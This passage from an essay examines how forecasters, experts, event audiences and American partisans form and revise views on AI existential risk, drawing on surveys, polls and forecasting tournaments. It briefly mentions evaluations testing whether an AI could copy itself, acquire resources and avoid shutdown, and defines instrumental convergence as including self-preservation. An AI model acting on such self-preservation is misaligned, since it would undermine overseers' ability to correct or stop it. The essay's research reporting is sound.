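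Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues treat as moderate evidence that the two sides had engaged properly. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that there was no evidence people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. The subtitle of Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration". But the project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it provides little evidence about how a less committed person would respond.

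The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The last row of the table covers outcomes less extreme than extinction, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of such an outcome within 1,000 years, so their optimism was mainly about this century. Some of them also said that a 1 percent risk of catastrophe was high.

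If the skeptics had rejected the danger because they couldn't bear to think about it, they should also have rejected the idea that it could arise within the next 1,000 years. However, a disaster centuries away may be easier to accept, because it threatens nobody they know and doesn't require them to change anything now.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. This is weak evidence against the idea that pessimists resist any reassurance, although the increased attention also suggested that warnings like theirs were working.

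Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from broader views about how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as those of large mammals after humans reached new continents. These starting points act like priors, and neither is obviously a product of wishful thinking.

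The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. This distrust is reasonable if they apply it equally to long arguments that AI will be safe.

### What they said would change their minds

Participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

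The skeptics gave such a finding only about a 1 percent chance. Karger says that if it did happen, they would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe about tenfold, from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. They were therefore prepared to treat the finding as strong evidence. If it didn't happen, a consistent skeptic should lower her estimate only slightly, to about 0.09 percent, because she hadn't expected it. The concerned participants would become less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding.

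Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much this question should narrow the disagreement on average, allowing for how likely each answer was. For a typical pair of opponents, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if everyone responded to the result exactly as they said they would.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The skeptics' best questions concerned new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned participants' best questions concerned research on making AI systems act as people intend. Karger adds that a war between major powers would also affect the concerned group's views. Each group may therefore think the other is ignoring decisive evidence, when in fact the other never saw it that way.

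Still, a stated commitment is useful because people can check it later. If METR reports the dangerous abilities and a skeptic stays at 0.1 percent, she will have to explain what was wrong with her earlier judgment. In Lilley and Wheaton's experiment, people largely kept such promises on the exact question they had answered but not on related ones. A skeptic could raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe as promised and still find new reasons to oppose regulation.

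Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers to notice important evidence, though some may not want to disagree with friends. This is a problem for people outside both groups, because the members of each group could be waiting for one another to change their minds first.

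### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers to the subject seem easier to persuade. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI might cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

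*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event where 89 of the roughly 180 people present estimated, before and after, the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from one range to another. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

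| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Rose | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance, but the smaller rises among people more familiar with the subject form a clearer pattern. A fair listener who knows the arguments has already taken them into account, so hearing them again shouldn't change their view much. A biased listener with rebuttals ready wouldn't change their view much either, so the pattern fits both explanations.

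People's starting estimates did not reliably predict who changed their estimates. This is consistent with parallel updating and gives no sign that the talk made doubters more skeptical. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so it probably included few firm skeptics.

Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from pressure to agree with the speaker. Random drift is a less likely cause, since 29 people moved up and only six moved down. People also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, and those who had just changed their minds might have concluded that they hadn't known much before. That alone would produce some of the pattern in the table. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which is another reason for someone else to replicate it.

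### Experts who read a short passage

In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks are overstated, before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy about technology more generally, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction.

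Experts became slightly more worried after reading a passage, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the different passages had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. If people who disliked their passage were more likely to quit, the results would also understate resistance.

Field suggests that the experts may have been defensive. They are less likely here to have known the arguments already, because 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek similar things, such as resources and self-preservation. But a passage that takes less than five minutes to read may not contain enough evidence to change an expert's mind.

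Field also suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −.23, so this knowledge accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Unfamiliarity may contribute, but most of the disagreement must have other sources.

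Participants in the survey rated how "plausible and convincing" they found their passage, and Russell's was rated highest. Field reported the ratings by passage rather than by camp, so they don't show whether optimists rated the warnings lower than pessimists did, as would be expected from biased assimilation. The survey also had no passage arguing that AI is safe, so it couldn't test for the same bias in pessimists.

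Some participants also wrote what they found most implausible. One objected that the passage naively extended a trend, and that past trends can't predict the future. The objection may be fair to a particular graph, but a skeptic who applied it evenly would also have to give up the forecast that AI will keep improving slowly. Everyone was asked for flaws, so the answers can't show who would have looked for them unprompted.

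### Facts, causes and forecasts

Koçak and colleagues analysed arguments from podcasts, but most of the speakers never met, so these were not exchanges. The researchers used language models to compare 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and to look for the claims on which each pair of arguments differed. The table covers root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The middle column shows the share each kind of claim would have if people disagreed about all kinds equally often.

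| Kind of claim | Expected share | Actual share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. More generally, pessimists tended to describe dangerous goals emerging in systems that nobody fully controls, while optimists tended to answer that engineers design AI and needn't give it the drives that would make it harmful.

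This matches the forecasting projects, where people often agreed about the near future and disagreed about what would follow. It also fits Kunda's prediction that wishes influence beliefs most where evidence is ambiguous, because a misstated current fact is easier to correct than an optimistic forecast. But unbiased people would also disagree most where they have the least evidence to share. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers believed what they said.

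The pessimists' arguments were slightly longer, and the difference between pessimistic and neutral arguments remained after Koçak and colleagues allowed for topic, profession, gender and time. The pessimists may have expected hostile listeners. Koçak and colleagues similarly guess that pessimists on this podcast felt they had to argue more fully. But the difference is small, and an argument can also be longer because the idea takes more explaining.

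Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models seem to have extracted people's arguments fairly accurately. But speakers often left their values unstated and the models had to infer them, so values may matter more than the table suggests.

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The next table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

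| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the other group had. This favours the experts' view of AI progress, but the outcomes are not independent evidence, because the same rapid improvement in language models was behind all of them.

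Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended current trends, which counts against the expert's view that trends can't predict the future. People's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, so the early results don't show whether optimists or pessimists are better at judging the risk of catastrophe.

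Faster AI progress should still matter to the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration. They put the chance of severe harm from AI over 1,000 years at 30 percent, but did not expect AI to replace humans as the dominant force until about 2450. If that date should be much earlier, some of the risk they assigned to later centuries belongs in this one, unless they also have reason to think society will adapt faster.

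The underestimates continued after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including the author's own. Todd had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was bolder than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

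Some people overestimated AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of extremely rapid AI development and found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they described, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had also slightly overestimated progress.

Superforecasters, academic researchers and the general public all underestimated AI progress, and so did Todd, who had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Because their hopes differed so much, the long run of underestimates is more likely to have come from a shared forecasting method than from a shared wish not to believe in fast progress. Todd blames two ordinary errors: doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last, and misjudging how quickly test scores rise once they leave the bottom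 of the scale.

The tournament's climate questions make it look even less likely that a single wish explains the forecasts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts therefore expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Hope might explain their hydrogen forecasts, or experts might generally expect their own field to advance quickly.

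It would be better evidence of motive if people had erred toward the answer they stood to gain from. The heads of AI companies had the most to gain from predicting rapid progress, and they did overestimate it. But their predictions were more accurate than those of most people with less at stake, probably in part because they could see unreleased systems.

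## Whether views of AI risk are sorting by party and culture

The forecasters and the Harvard audience had chosen to spend time on arguments about AI. Most people haven't, and may rely on their party instead. Americans would then judge new evidence about AI partly by which side it seemed to help, as many already do with climate change.

Opinions are sorting when they increasingly match people's party or cultural group, even if nobody's view becomes more extreme. Suppose 50 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI. If 20 more Democrats start to worry and 20 Republicans stop, the overall average stays at 50%, even though 70 Democrats and only 30 Republicans are now worried.

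A party gap is better evidence of sorting if it grows when pollsters repeat the same question, appears on many different questions, and follows cues from party leaders. A gap in a single poll doesn't establish sorting, because it may be old or may come from the wording of the question.

### How the party gap reversed

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the two parties are now about equally worried. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. The share of Republicans who were more concerned fell from 59 percent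 in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025.

In 2023, the share of people who were worried was 13 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2025, it was one point higher among Democrats, a difference that could easily be chance. Nine points of this 14-point shift came from Republicans becoming less worried and five from Democrats becoming more worried. Opinions on this question therefore became less sorted by party.

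Another survey found little difference between the parties. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Among Democrats, 48.7 percent chose one of the two highest ratings, compared with 47.0 percent of Republicans.

By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC research centre, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a poll reported by YouGov, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

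Two other polls from 2026 were about regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that most people surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes an AI Policy Institute poll on whether the government should formally review the most advanced models before their wide release.

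| Source | Date and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop | June 2025, 5,023 people | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025, 2,519 people | AI very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026, 1,330 people | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
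| Miami Herald | June 2026 | Government should review advanced models before release | 76% | 64% |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | Risks of AI very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 people | AI developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

These polls asked different questions, so subtracting one gap from another doesn't measure how fast the parties moved apart. Democrats have also long been more willing to regulate business, which could explain the two gaps on regulation even if the parties were equally worried. The best evidence of a new gap in worry is therefore the contrast between the two surveys from 2025 and the two from September 2026. The September gaps are too large to be due to chance. If about 900 of AP-NORC's participants came from each party, the margin of error on its 22-point gap would be about 6 points.

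Age probably explains little of the party gap, although younger voters lean Democratic and have reason to fear for entry-level jobs. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 gave AI one of the two highest risk ratings, compared with 44 percent of people aged 65 and over. Even if every Democrat were in the youngest group and every Republican in the oldest, this difference would create a party gap of only 13 points.

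Party is still a weak guide to what any one person thinks about AI risk. If the parties were equal in size, 65 percent of the partisans who called the risks very serious in the YouGov poll would be Democrats, compared with 50 percent if the parties agreed.

### What both parties want

Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults gave high priority to the first two. The parties differed more on limiting environmental harm and on competing with other countries.

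Both of these were political disputes long before AI. The pattern therefore fits Kahan's later account, in which a risk becomes divisive when people connect it to an older conflict. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Democrats who care about the environment would prioritize it when regulating any industry.

Regulation has majority support in both parties, though the majority is larger among Democrats. More than half of Republicans said the government had done too little, and almost two-thirds supported reviewing advanced models. The gap between the parties on reviewing models was half the gap on whether the government had done too little, perhaps because people who say the government has done too little are also criticising the Trump administration. But the two questions came from separate polls with different dates and methods, which may also explain the difference.

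Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 91 percent considered it important for the country to set guardrails for AI.

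The national figures on standards and guardrails are so high that support must extend well into both parties. If Republicans are 30 percent of adults, at least 53 percent of them support safety standards, even if all the adults who don't are Republicans. The same calculation gives at least 70 percent of Republicans for guardrails. For concern about human survival, the minimum is only 10 percent, so the parties could differ widely even though the national figure is 73 percent.

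People who worry about human survival fear different things. In the same poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone who fears an enemy's use of AI may want her own country to develop it faster, whereas fear of losing control of AI may lead people to want everyone to slow down.

### The risk and the race with China

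People can agree that AI is dangerous and disagree about whether to slow it down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from that September in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries, including China.

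Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each give an AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance, but the Republican also thinks that if America slows down, China will build the same systems with fewer precautions. The Republican could reasonably say that AI isn't developing too quickly in the United States while the Democrat says it is, even though they agree about the danger. Disagreements of this kind may explain some of the gap in the AP-NORC poll. They don't explain the YouGov gap as well, because respondents to that poll judged how serious the risks were rather than what to do about them.

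His view of China might be motivated. If he wants to support the president's policy, believing that slowing down is dangerous lets him do so without denying the risk. The polls can't show whether people chose the policy or the belief about China first.

### AI, or the people in charge of it

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Democrats were more worried in 2026, under Donald Trump, who has embraced the technology. Perhaps people trust AI more when their own party oversees it.

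Pew's questions about regulators support this idea. In a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Distrust of the administration is the more obvious reason for Democrats to trust their own country less than the EU, though some may prefer Europe's more cautious rules.

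Annenberg's survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but not by much, since the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Few people can have known what Harris would have done about AI, so most probably answered from their general opinion of the two politicians.

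The best like-for-like evidence of a growing partisan gap comes from an annual poll, reported by Axios (2026), that scores the reputations of well-known American brands. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, although its products are similar to OpenAI's. If people were reacting only to the technology, the two companies should have similar gaps. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to let it use the company's AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. This may have made some Democrats like Anthropic more and some Republicans like it less, offsetting a general Republican preference for AI companies. But this is only one exception, and a company's reputation depends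 on more than how dangerous people think its products are.

Axios also reports that 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. This is weaker evidence than the reputation scores, because people often misjudge how much their opinions have changed. Participants in the death penalty experiments, for example, reported moving apart, but repeated measurements of their opinions mostly showed no such change.

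Opposition to Trump can't explain all of the Democrats' growing worry. Most of the increase in Pew's figures, from 31 to 46 percent, came between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a likelier cause. Republicans' worry later declined, which fits the idea that Trump reassured them, but they may also have become used to AI, or people who like technology may have joined the party. Pew's party averages don't show whether individuals changed their opinion of AI or their party.

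A future change of president would be a better test. If people mainly trust whatever their own party oversees, the gap should reverse again under a Democratic president who supports AI. If Democrats remain the more worried party, worry about AI will have become a more lasting part of party identity. The September polls were taken before the November 2026 midterms, so they also can't show whether the campaign partly caused the gap.

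### Whether voters follow their leaders

Republican voters have received mixed signals on AI regulation. Toscano and Stone (2026) recount in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Republican leaders twice failed to pass a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Trump then ordered officials to propose a national policy that would be "minimally burdensome" to AI companies.

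According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempt to override state laws and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights". The Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were largely "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

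Republican voters have become less worried about AI, as one would expect if they followed Trump, but most still want more regulation than he does. They may be following DeSantis and other Republicans on regulation, or they may not be following anyone.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll by The New York Times and Siena in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. In AP-NORC's poll later that month, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with the Democrats on AI and that 71 percent of people preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. People are unlikely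 to take their opinion from a party if they don't know its position or don't trust it on AI.

Polls can't show whether leaders persuade voters or follow them. An experiment could, by giving everyone the same warning about AI and randomly attributing it to a Democrat or a Republican. If people's reactions depended on the party named, that would show that party cues influence them, though the reason might be that they consider their own party better informed. On other issues, party cues in real news stories have mostly had modest effects on policy opinions.

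In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind without party labels. In late 2024, they recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, while the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. In a comparison group that read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

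The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who started out positive about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people who started out negative responded more to the optimistic one, so the statements brought people closer together. In the nanotechnology experiment, balanced information instead moved people with different worldviews apart.

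Battiston and colleagues suggest this may be why parties had not made AI a central issue, since parties look for issues that divide voters. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. But because no statement came from a named party, the experiment can't show how voters would react if their own leaders took a side. The experiment was also about jobs and the economy, so people might respond differently to arguments about extinction.

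Other researchers see more potential for party conflict. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. They found four sets of beliefs about how AI affects the economy. People who saw AI as a threat wanted to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt, such as through retraining. These beliefs tended to match people's party. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could exploit this division, but a single survey can't show whether the division is growing.

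### Cultural values

Cultural cognition theory predicts that individualists will welcome new technologies and egalitarians will distrust them. In 2021, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), using questions adapted from Kahan's worldview scales. As predicted, people who scored higher on individualism tended to be more favourable to AI, but so did people who scored higher on egalitarianism.

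Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians are the usual opponents in disputes over risk. If individualism and egalitarianism raised support for AI by the same amount, these two groups would be about equally supportive, because each holds one of the two values. Egalitarian individualists would support AI most and hierarchical communitarians least. The survey measured each value separately, so it didn't test this directly, but the result may help explain why AI did not at first divide Americans along the usual lines.

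O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians liked AI because they expected automated decisions to weaken social hierarchies. They may no longer expect this. John Gerzema, who heads the company that runs the reputation poll, told Axios that Americans are now divided over whether AI is "a benefactor or a 'broligarchy'". If egalitarians now see AI as a source of power for a few rich men, their values should make them more hostile to it. Repeating the 2021 survey would show whether they have become more hostile.

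The values in the survey predicted attitudes fairly well. A model based on age, income, politics and similar characteristics explained 13 percent of the variation in how much people expected to benefit from AI, and adding the four values raised this to 27 percent. However, one of those values was distrust of technology, measured with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Some of the improvement therefore shows only that people who distrust technology also distrust AI.

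The survey also found that conservatives were less supportive of AI in general, but more supportive of its use in predictive policing and autonomous weapons. They were warier of government regulation too. Their opinions of the police, the armed forces and the government may have influenced their answers as much as their opinion of AI did.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also looked for motivated reasoning among people with technical training. They surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI, most of whom worked in computing. On a five-point scale, the students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did. But they rated recommendation systems, which make the industry a lot of money, 0.16 points lower. The students also differed from the public in age, income and values, which could explain much of their enthusiasm. The evidence is mixed. Only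 about 12 percent of the students worked directly in AI, so most had less at stake than AI developers do.

### When conservatives saw AI as riskier

The five studies in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) were done before the party gap reversed. In the first, 400 people recruited online said how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. More conservative people were less comfortable with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis by AI, and saw both as riskier. The relationship was weak, with conservatism explaining 1 to 4 percent of the variation in comfort.

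Castelo and Ward attributed conservatives' greater wariness of AI to their greater sensitivity to threats. In another study, with 502 people, conservatives saw more risk than liberals did in letting AI drive a car but not in letting it recommend music. This fits their explanation, because a poor music recommendation does little harm.

Castelo and Ward then tried to reassure conservatives through moral reframing. Some participants read that AI in healthcare would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity that the researchers expected conservatives to like. Others read that it would make access to good care fairer. Conservatives supported AI in healthcare about equally after the purity argument (6.76) and the fairness argument (6.51), though the study included only about 54 of them. Liberals were less supportive after the purity argument (7.07) than after the fairness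 argument (7.90). In a final study of 200 conservatives, Castelo and Ward added appeals to tradition and loyalty and again found no difference (6.23 and 6.26).

Republicans were once more worried about AI than Democrats, but the gap reversed within a few years. A lasting sensitivity to threats would not explain the reversal, since it should have kept Republicans more worried, especially as AI took on more important tasks. The findings on party aren't directly comparable with those of Castelo and Ward, who asked mostly about particular uses of AI and measured conservatism rather than party. In their first study, conservatism wasn't reliably related to how risky people thought it was to rely on AI in general. Conservatives may still be more nervous than liberals about driverless cars, even if Republicans now worry less about AI as a political issue.

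### Evidence from other countries

If American opinion depends on who is president, other countries may not be divided in the same way. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, and left-right ideology did not predict it.

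Participants also chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety before innovation. People on the left and right had similar preferences, while people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. So at the end of 2025, people's beliefs about AI seem to have mattered more internationally than their general politics.

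The result is less informative about the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg tested the effect of ideology across all seven countries combined, and only 2,012 participants were American. If left and right differed by 20 percentage points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the combined difference would be about 3 points. The survey also took place only two months after Eom and colleagues found almost no party gap among Americans.
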